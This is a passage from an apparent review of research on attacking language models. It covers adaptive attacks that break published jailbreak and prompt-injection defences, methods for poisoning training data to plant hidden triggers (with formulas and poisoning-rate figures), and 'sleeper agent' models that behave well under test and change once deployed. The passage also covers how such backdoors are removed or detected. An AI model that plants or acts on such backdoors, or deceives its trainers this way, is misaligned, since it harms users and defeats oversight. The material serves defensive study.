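The perplexity filter flagged no prompts at any of five settings. Erase-and-check had the same average success rate whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as one would expect if the harmful content is not in a suffix.

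Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe. Their main example is that the attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rate also fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, which blocked nothing and so can't have caused the fall. Results for the same prompts evidently varied by more than ten points for reasons unrelated to the defence. The experiment shows more convincingly that the defences failed to protect the models, since none came close to stopping the attacks on both vulnerable models.

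These prompts were not designed to defeat any of the defences. The same mismatch had appeared with classifiers, where ONION had difficulty detecting triggers that fit the text and perplexity checks missed most of BAE's fluent substitutions.

### Attacks that know the defence

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. In machine learning, the corresponding rule is that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), this rule became established mainly through research on images. Researchers repeatedly published defences that stopped existing attacks, and others then broke them with variants of simple, known methods. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting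 adversarial examples.

Schwinn and colleagues warned in October 2023 that research on language models was about to repeat this history. They asked researchers to state exactly which parts of the prompt and how many tokens an attacker can change, whether images are allowed, whether the attacker can access embeddings, and what counts as success. They argued that the narrower these conditions are, the more likely a defence is to fail when someone loosens them.

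Jain and colleagues had been more hopeful a month earlier. They thought many commercial systems need not withstand an attacker with full access, because their operators can keep a filter or paraphraser secret. Text attacks were also so slow that even simple defences might make them impractical. But they warned that better search methods could leave language models as vulnerable as image classifiers.

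In the largest test, in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggested changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and adapted it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

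| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasize the user's real task | Above 95% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |
| PIGuard | Screens the input with a classifier | 71% |

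MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. Attackers can succeed more often when they know about the defence. Against MELON, the same kind of search succeeded only 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

Three of the four screening tools that Nasr and colleagues tested were BERT-based classifiers trained to recognise known attacks. These classifiers guarded a chat model, but they were the same kind of model that TextFooler fooled in 2019, and attackers could again use their confidence scores to guide a search. The tools still stop careless attackers, and the researchers consider them useful as one layer of protection.

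Jain and colleagues were partly right that text optimizers were weak. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommended methods that work directly with text. The attackers succeeded because they had other search methods.

Most of the 12 defences in the 2025 test were meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and none was a perplexity filter, a paraphraser or a form of randomized smoothing. The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. The training-based defences they broke were mostly trained on attacks prepared in advance. In image research, however, only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. The test therefore does not show how well adversarial training in embedding or latent space would resist attack.

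Some newer work does include adaptive tests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a smoothing defence that disrupts a prompt and then repairs it. The paper tests two versions of the defence against an adapted form of PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, and reports attack success rates of 2% to 40%. PAIR makes relatively few attempts, so this test was much easier than those the 12 earlier defences faced.

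## Hidden triggers planted in training data

An attacker who can add to a model's training data can plant a weakness instead of having to find one in the finished model. Dai and Chen did so in 2019 by teaching a film-review classifier to treat a remark about a 3D film as a sign of praise. Researchers have since changed the kind of trigger and what the model does when it appears, and have revised their estimate of how much training data an attacker must control.

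### Trigger, payload and poisoning rate

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a text model chooses a trigger, a payload and a poisoning rate. The trigger can be any feature of the input text, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker changes or adds. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, define the attack on a classifier formally. In slightly simplified notation, the poisoned training set is

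𝔻′ = (𝔻 − {(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) : *i* ∈ *I*}) ∪ {(*x*<sub>i</sub>′, *t*) : *i* ∈ *I*}

Here 𝔻 is the clean training set and *I* is the list of examples that the attacker picks. The attacker adds the trigger to each picked text *x*<sub>i</sub>, which becomes *x*<sub>i</sub>′, and changes its label *y*<sub>i</sub> to the attacker's target label *t*. The poisoning rate is |*I*| / |𝔻|.

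Suppose a training set contains 10,000 restaurant reviews. The attacker picks 100 negative ones, adds a remark about parking to each and relabels them as positive, for a poisoning rate of 1%. If no other review mentions parking, every review that does is labeled positive, and the classifier can easily learn the link. If 400 other reviews mention parking and half of them are positive, only 300 of the 500 reviews that mention parking are labeled positive. Attackers therefore look for triggers that are rare in ordinary text.

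To measure success, researchers add the trigger to test texts that don't have the label *t* and count how many the classifier now labels *t*.

### Words, sentence structures and styles

The simplest rare trigger is a meaningless word. In 2020 Keita Kurita and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT by inserting two-letter tokens at random places in the training texts. When Qi and colleagues ran a similar attack on film reviews, it succeeded every time, and accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 92.2% to 90.9%. But ONION, a defense that deletes words that are improbable in context, can often remove such tokens.

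In 2021 a group at Tsinghua University published three triggers that insert no fixed word or sentence. Fanchao Qi, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun worked on all three and had also worked on ONION, so they were partly trying to beat their own defence.

Qi, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Turn the Combination Lock*, used a combination of word substitutions as the trigger. According to *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the replacements share a sememe and a part of speech with the original words, much like those in the group's earlier particle swarm attack. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) explains that the program that chooses the words trains alongside the classifier until the classifier responds reliably to its choices. This suits an attacker who supplies a finished model better than one who can only add examples to someone else's dataset.

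Qi and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% for these learned substitutions. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports 92% on film reviews, and about 59% for simple substitutions without the learning step. Its defence works well against triggers that don't fit their context, but it lowered the 92% success rate by less than three percentage points.

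*Hidden Killer* uses a sentence structure as the trigger, one that opens with a subordinate clause. In an invented example, "The soup was cold because the kitchen was slow" would become "Because the kitchen was slow, the soup was cold". The researchers made the poisoned texts with a paraphrasing network that Iyyer and colleagues had built in 2018 to attack already trained classifiers, and they cite it in describing their method. This backdoor attack therefore clearly inherited a tool from research on adversarial examples. It succeeded 98% of the time against BERT on film reviews and more than 99% of the time on two other tasks. Rarer structures worked better as triggers. A structure found in 32% of the training sentences gave a success rate of 89%, while the chosen one, found in 0.01%, gave 97%.

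The third trigger is a writing style. Qi and colleagues poisoned texts with the same paraphrasing system they used to restyle reviews when attacking finished classifiers. They measured how well a classifier could tell each style from ordinary text and chose the most recognisable, that of the Bible. Success rates ranged from 90% to 98% across three tasks and three classifiers. With the style of tweets, which the classifier recognised least well, the rate on film reviews was 72%. They argue that a style is harder to learn than an inserted word because it is more abstract.

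These results are for BERT on film reviews. The last column gives an F1 score, which would be 100 if annotators flagged every poisoned text and no clean ones.

| Trigger | Success rate | Success rate with ONION | Annotators' F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40% | 73 |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81% | 87 |
| Sentence structure | 98% | 98% | 10 |
| Writing style | 95% | 95% | 15 |

The first three rows come from *Hidden Killer* and the fourth from the paper on style. The style paper also tested a fixed sentence against ONION on the same dataset, and found a success rate of 31%, compared with 81% in *Hidden Killer*. ONION's effect evidently depends on details of the set-up. In both papers, however, deleting single words does almost nothing against a trigger made of grammar or style.

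The annotators' low scores show that individual poisoned texts look normal, but a whole poisoned dataset may not. *Hidden Killer* poisoned at least 20% of BERT's training data. At a 20% rate, a set of 6,920 film-review sentences would contain about 1,400 with a structure that normally occurs about once in a set that size. An owner who ran a grammar parser over the data would notice the excess.

Qi and colleagues also found that the grammar trigger worked less well on an LSTM, which was worse at recognising the structure. They suggested that more powerful models might be more susceptible to backdoors because they can learn more kinds of feature.

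### A trigger that innocent people type

Each of these attacks needs somebody to put the trigger into the text the model later reads. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, removed that requirement by using trigger phrases that people already write, such as the title of a James Bond film. Anyone who names the film in a review then sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists. None of the poisoned examples for their classifier contains any token of the trigger phrase, so an owner who searches the data for the phrase won't find them.

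To build such examples, the attacker has to choose the poisoned data 𝔻<sub>poison</sub> that minimises

ℒ<sub>adv</sub>( 𝔻<sub>adv</sub> ; argmin<sub>θ</sub> ℒ<sub>train</sub>(𝔻<sub>clean</sub> ∪ 𝔻<sub>poison</sub> ; θ) )

The inner part is the owner's training, which finds the weights θ that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. The outer part applies the trained model to 𝔻<sub>adv</sub>, a set of negative sentences containing the trigger phrase, and measures how far it is from calling them positive. An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate. The program instead takes a single training step,

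θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − η ∇ℒ<sub>train</sub>(𝔻<sub>clean</sub> ∪ 𝔻<sub>poison</sub> ; θ<sub>t</sub>)

where η is the size of the step, and computes how a change to each poisoned token would alter ℒ<sub>adv</sub> afterwards. It uses this gradient to shortlist 50 replacements for each position, then tests them. The researchers took the ranking from the 2019 paper on universal triggers, which has the same first author, and they cite it beside the method. Gradient-guided token search therefore passed into data poisoning three years before GCG applied it to chat models. Each poisoned example begins as a sentence that contains the phrase, and the program keeps replacing tokens until none of the phrase is left.

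When a training set of 67,439 examples included 50 poisoned ones that didn't contain the Bond film's title, the classifier labelled 49% of the negative sentences about the film as positive, compared with 100% when the 50 examples did contain the title. Hiding the title also often produced broken English that a careful reader might question. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

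The same paper also describes attacks on models that generate text. The researchers poisoned a language model to write negative sentences after the words "Apple iPhone". With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its continuations were negative. They found this harder than changing a classifier's label, since even examples that named the phone had no effect until there were at least 50. They also made a translation system turn the German for "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, though they allowed the word "coffee" in the poisoned examples for this task.

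### From a wrong label to free behaviour

Instruction tuning allowed backdoors to spread from one task to another. Developers often build instruction datasets from outside submissions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who adds a few examples to such a dataset. They poisoned some tasks and tested the model on others.

To choose effective examples, they started from a much simpler model, which adds up a weight for each word or phrase to get a total score *z*, with high scores meaning praise. If a text is labelled "positive", the gradient for the trigger's weight *w*<sub>T</sub> is

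∂*L*/∂*w*<sub>T</sub> = −*x*<sub>T</sub> / (1 + e<sup>z</sup>)

where *x*<sub>T</sub> is the number of times the trigger appears. Training raises the weight most when this number is strongly negative. For a text that sounds hostile, with *z* = −3, each mention of the trigger contributes −0.95. For one that sounds friendly, with *z* = 3, it contributes only −0.05. The best poison is therefore a text that repeats the trigger and sounds negative but has a positive label. The researchers ranked real texts by these two properties, using a language model to judge the tone.

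In one study, researchers trained models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets and placed 100 poisoned examples containing the trigger "James Bond" in five of those datasets. On 13 tasks that the models had never seen, a model with 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the name as positive. The rate fell to 55.6% in a stricter test, where every poisoned example had to have a correct label so that a person checking it would find no error.

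The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these mistakes as one with 770 million parameters. But larger models were less vulnerable to a more ambitious attack, which aimed to ruin the model's answers on any task. The poisoned examples gave the trigger phrase itself as the answer. When the phrase appeared in a new task, the model's outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Test scores fell by an average of 37 points for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

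Wan and colleagues also found that poisoned examples lowered scores on new tasks more when they were spread over more training tasks. Scores fell by at least 42.9 points when 756 poisoned examples were spread over 36 tasks. Putting the same number into only two tasks lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model.

Later in 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used a backdoor to switch off refusals by poisoning the kind of human feedback that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT (summarized in Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). A dishonest labeller could, for example, rank a harmful answer above a refusal whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The trained chat model then complies with harmful requests that include the trigger and refuses the rest. Like a universal GCG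 suffix, the trigger works on many requests, but the attacker chooses it in advance instead of searching for it.

In 2024 Yiming Zhang, Rando, Tramèr and others poisoned the data used in pretraining instead, the long first stage in which a language model learns from web pages and other text. They showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of that data can plant backdoors for several purposes, such as making the model produce gibberish.

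By 2026 the payload could also be an action. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger, using as little as two minutes of real recordings of that person. In one test, the compromised model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript when the target spoke. AI agents using unmodified GPT-4o and Claude models received the transcripts as user messages in a simulated bank and carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. As with the Bond title, the victim supplies the trigger, but the attacker needs more access because this method involves fine-tuning the speech model, not just adding to its training data.

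### The triggers still in use

Fixed words and phrases are still used as triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) tested a defence against rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the grammar trigger from *Hidden Killer*, poisoning 10% of the texts outside the target class. It did not use writing style or learned word substitutions as triggers, though *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) still included style among its test attacks. Two papers are weak evidence, but learned substitution, the most complicated of the older triggers to set up, seems the most likely to have fallen out of use.

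The 2026 paper's citations also obscure where its triggers came from. It credits the fixed-phrase trigger to Jia and Liang's 2017 attack on question answering, which planted nothing in training data. Dai and Chen's 2019 backdoor is the closer source. For rare-token triggers, it cites Gu and colleagues' work on images, although Kurita and colleagues had already adapted that method to text.

Studies of chat models have also used simple strings, such as the three invented Latin-sounding words in Souly and colleagues' experiments on refusals. Krčo and colleagues mention two newer kinds of trigger, one made up of several strings scattered through a conversation and another in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. They cite the Tsinghua work and the 2020 paper on concealed poisoning as earlier attacks on language software, which shows that they knew of those attacks but not that they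 built on them.

The Tsinghua group wanted triggers that a person inspecting the data would miss. Nobody can read all of the text used to pretrain a large language model, so an attacker has less reason to make each poisoned document look natural. The poisoned documents in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues contain hundreds of random tokens. Those researchers say that a backdoor must stay covert, meaning that the model must behave normally without the trigger. They point out that people from one social group may share habits of sentence structure, so an attacker could still use grammar as a trigger to single them out.

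### Counting documents instead of percentages

Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, the attacker must supply more documents as models grow. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the attacker needs a fixed percentage.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, an amount that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset. For each combination, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for 72 models in all.

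A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

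The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the successful attacks, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, which gives a poisoning rate of

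420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

At the 0.1% poisoning rate assumed in the 2024 work, the attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 620 times as many.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
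| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The 2024 study showed that poisoning 0.1% of the training data was enough, but it did not show that an attacker needed that much. It also trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so its results could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned examples mattered.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison by extra clean text. The results for the smaller models suggest that dilution is weak to begin with, because doubling or halving the clean text made little difference to a model of the same size. However, that covers only a fourfold range.

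The researchers also tested another payload, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switches off refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests that contained the trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, even though the amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of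 harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it. Similar but incorrect triggers worked 7% of the time.

The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*<sup>−*q*</sup>, where *q* = 0.86<sup>β</sup>

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than the very weak effect of dataset size.

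The researchers repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings had a much larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned ones needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, 16-fold.

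Earlier poisoning attacks had often used small numbers of examples too, although many papers emphasised percentages.

| Attack | Training data | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Chen, 2019 | 10,000 reviews | 100 | 1% |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2020 | 67,439 film-review texts | 50 | 0.07% |
| Wan and colleagues, 2023 | About 5,000 instruction examples | 100 | 2% |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens |

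These attacks had different payloads and measures of success, so the table can't establish a common threshold. The papers from 2020 and 2023 already reported absolute numbers, and Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 result of 100 examples. They added the test needed to tell whether the count or the percentage matters, by varying the amount of clean data separately.

### How far the result reaches

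The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple payload, which makes the model produce gibberish. This is a nuisance, but it does not give an attacker dangerous information or control over an agent. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have tested a backdoor against refusals at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as malicious actions by an agent in particular circumstances, would take more documents.

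The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are spread across batches, the groups of examples that a model processes in one training step. The attack on Pythia needed more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same batch. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the model learned the switch to German after about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data when the rest of the set-up stays the same.

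The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show whether the pattern holds for much larger ones. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger datasets give an attacker more places to insert material while the amount needed stays about the same. This argument assumes that the material gets through the developer's filters, which the experiments did not test. Documents full of random tokens might be easier to filter out than documents that teach a subtler behaviour.

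Getting text into a training set may not be the main obstacle to planting a backdoor. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. By that estimate, a determined attacker could meet even the older requirement of 0.1%. Far more people could carry out an attack that required only 250 documents, provided that the backdoor survives the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model.

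## Whether triggers survive retraining and can be found

A poisoned model usually goes through more training before anyone uses it. A company may download a language model and train it to filter spam, or a developer may train it to refuse harmful requests. The attacker gains nothing if that training erases the backdoor. Researchers were testing whether backdoors survive retraining in text classifiers in 2020, four years before the best-known experiment on chat models.

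### Fine-tuning a poisoned model

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned copy of BERT and waits for people to fine-tune it on their own data. Hiding a payload in a network's weights was an older idea, which Krčo and colleagues trace to work by Geigel in 2013. The new difficulty was that the attacker no longer controlled the last stage of training. The attacker needs weights θ<sub>P</sub> that still contain the backdoor afterwards:

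θ<sub>P</sub> = argmin ℒ<sub>P</sub>(FT(θ))

Here FT is the user's fine-tuning, and ℒ<sub>P</sub> is low when the trigger produces the attacker's label. If ℒ<sub>FT</sub> is the user's own loss and η is the size of a training step, the user's first step changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η ∇ℒ<sub>P</sub> · ∇ℒ<sub>FT</sub>

In an invented model with two weights, suppose ∇ℒ<sub>P</sub> is (1, 2), ∇ℒ<sub>FT</sub> is (2, −3) and η is 0.01. The product of the gradients is −4, so the backdoor's loss rises by 0.04 and the backdoor gets weaker. If ∇ℒ<sub>FT</sub> were (2, 1), the loss would fall by 0.04 and the user would be strengthening the backdoor without knowing it. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned model on

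ℒ<sub>P</sub>(θ) + λ max(0, −∇ℒ<sub>P</sub> · ∇ℒ<sub>FT</sub>)

The second term penalises weights at which the user's fine-tuning would work against the backdoor. An attacker who doesn't have the user's data can estimate ∇ℒ<sub>FT</sub> from a similar public dataset.

The attack's triggers were rare two-letter tokens such as "cf". Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that never appears in the user's data. One version of the attack also replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words such as "great" and "amazing", so that the model would easily associate the trigger with praise.

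In the main experiment, the user fine-tuned BERT on sentences from film reviews. The table gives the share of negative sentences that the trigger turned positive.

| Data the attacker used | Simple poisoning | With the gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own dataset | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB film reviews | 14.5% | 99.8% |
| Yelp business reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon product reviews | 100% | 100% |

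Simple poisoning survived fine-tuning in three cases out of four. In the IMDB case it also lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences to 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model, a drop that might have alerted the user. With the penalty, accuracy was 92.7%.

### A backdoor for any task

Kurita and colleagues' attack required the attacker to know roughly what task the user would train the model to do. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Their team included members of the Tsinghua group that developed the grammar and style triggers.

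A model like BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and the user adds a simple classifier that converts the list into a label. The attack, called NeuBA, trains the model to produce the same list **v**<sub>t</sub> whenever trigger *t* appears, whatever the rest of the text says:

*f*(*x* with trigger *t*) = **v**<sub>t</sub>

The user's classifier must then give every text containing that trigger the same label. The attacker doesn't know which label it will be, so NeuBA plants six triggers whose lists are far apart.

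Suppose one trigger produces the two-number list (1, 1) and another produces (−1, −1). A user trains a spam filter that multiplies the two numbers by 0.8 and −0.3, adds the results and calls anything above zero spam. The first trigger scores 0.5 and the second −0.5, so a spammer would use the second. If another user's filter had the weights −0.6 and 0.1, the scores would be reversed and the spammer would use the first. The spammer can find out which trigger to use by submitting each on its own.

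Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned copies of BERT to classify sentiment, toxic language and spam. For each label, the best trigger succeeded between 91.9% and 100% of the time, and performance on clean text stayed within half a point of an unpoisoned model's. They fine-tuned each model five times from different random starting points and reported the best result for each label, which makes these figures favourable, but in most cases the individual triggers also succeeded nearly every time. Of the defences they tried, pruning, which removes some of the network's neurons, looked the most promising.

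Researchers who later poisoned chat models knew of some of this work. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), the study in which attackers controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, cites Kurita and colleagues' paper and the papers on concealed poisoning and poisoned instruction tuning.

### Models that deceive their trainers

In 2024 work from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour from a chat model. They called models with such a behaviour sleeper agents. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors in these models resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

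Kurita and colleagues had worried about an outsider tampering with a model. The sleeper-agent work also considered a model that deceives its trainers without any outsider's involvement. Such a model would behave well while it appeared to be in training or under test, then change once it was in use. Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in a 2014 book. The trigger would be a sign that training was over, such as a date, rather than a code word an attacker types. Researchers can plant this behaviour to study whether training removes it, without waiting for a model to develop it.

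A planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises by itself. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour that is already there, but not that ordinary training produces one. Researchers also plant backdoors through narrow training on many similar examples. The resulting behaviour may be more separate from the model's other abilities than a naturally learned strategy would be, which could make it either easier or harder to remove. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) acknowledge in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the behaviours they planted may be easier to find than natural ones.

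The objection is much weaker against the other threat, data poisoning, because the behaviour a defender has to deal with in that case is deliberately planted.

### Backdoors that weaken

Backdoors do not always survive retraining. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text could weaken a backdoor. Other researchers have tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

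Latent adversarial training suits backdoor removal because it works on the network's internal activations and so doesn't need an input that sets off the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, reports that a targeted version improved the removal of backdoors from the models tested. The targeted version aims at a particular behaviour, so the defender needs some idea of what the backdoor does.

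Pruning has also had some success on chat models. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for tokens that act like a trigger, then find and remove the neurons most closely tied to their effect. On six open models, removing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% of its original value and preserved an average of 97% of the models' normal performance.

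Some of the backdoors in that study may have been unusually weak. In preliminary tests on two of the models, backdoors planted using 50 harmful requests worked only 18% to 70% of the time. Moving one trigger from the start of the prompt to the end lowered its success on Llama 2 from 66% to 18%, although Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's position hardly matters.

Cruder pruning gave mixed results in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues' benchmark of backdoored models. They removed half of each model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, or half of its other main layers. The average success rate of backdoors against refusal fell from about 21% to 10% and 7%, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by about a quarter, a large loss because guessing would earn 25%.

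Backdoors that made the model's tone negative were harder to remove without damage. Their success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. When the researchers removed 90% of the network, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while exam scores fell to the level of guessing. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting or even growing stronger, but the automated judge may have been misreading the output of a broken model.

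A user who retrains a model as a precaution can set off a backdoor by doing so. Krčo and colleagues cite an attack in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger.

### Working backwards to the trigger

A defender who can't rely on retraining can try to detect whether a model contains a backdoor. One approach, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger from the finished model. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced a well-known version for image classifiers in 2019, and by 2022 researchers had adapted the idea to text classifiers.

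In a simple form, the defender takes each label *c* in turn and searches for a short string τ that pushes every text towards it:

τ<sub>c</sub> = argmin<sub>τ</sub> 𝔼<sub>x</sub> [ ℒ(*c*, *f*(τ; *x*)) ]

To look for a planted trigger, a defender can search for the short string that most often changes a classifier's output to each label. Wallace and colleagues used almost the same search to attack classifiers with universal triggers. The defender then compares the labels. If the best string for "spam" changes the label of 30% of messages, while the best for "not spam" changes 99%, the second result suggests that somebody has planted a shortcut. It isn't proof, because universal triggers exist in clean classifiers too.

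The defender of a two-label classifier can search for a trigger once per label. A chat model has too many possible outputs for this approach. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 10<sup>45</sup> possible ten-token replies, and any of them could be the payload. The payload could also be a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, with no fixed wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger is also computationally infeasible for many modern models.

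Finding a trigger is easier for a defender who knows what the backdoor does. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for what would trigger a known bad action, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for changes to the model's internal numbers that produced the action, then compared these changes with known concepts. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

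### A scanner that uses the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft got the model to output its poisoned training data, so they did not need to search the vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

Their scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words. Because many poisoned examples contain the same trigger, the scanner then searches the outputs for recurring pieces of text, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

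Next, the scanner puts each recurring piece *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and computes

ℒ(*x*) = average over *p* of [ γℒ<sub>attn</sub> + δℒ<sub>ent</sub> + ζℒ<sub>div</sub> ]

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low total marks a likely trigger. The first part, ℒ<sub>attn</sub>, is low when the model processes the prompt without paying much attention to the suspicious text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a poisoned model tends to handle the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The third part, ℒ<sub>div</sub>, is low when the suspicious text makes the model's normal answer improbable.

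The middle part, ℒ<sub>ent</sub>, measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. Triggers that force a fixed reply cause a sharp drop like this.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. A candidate that only partly matches the trigger can still set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Models vary a lot in how close the match must be, and inexact triggers rarely worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments on refusals.

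The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, all but two of which they had poisoned themselves.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that gives a fixed reply | 41 | 36 |
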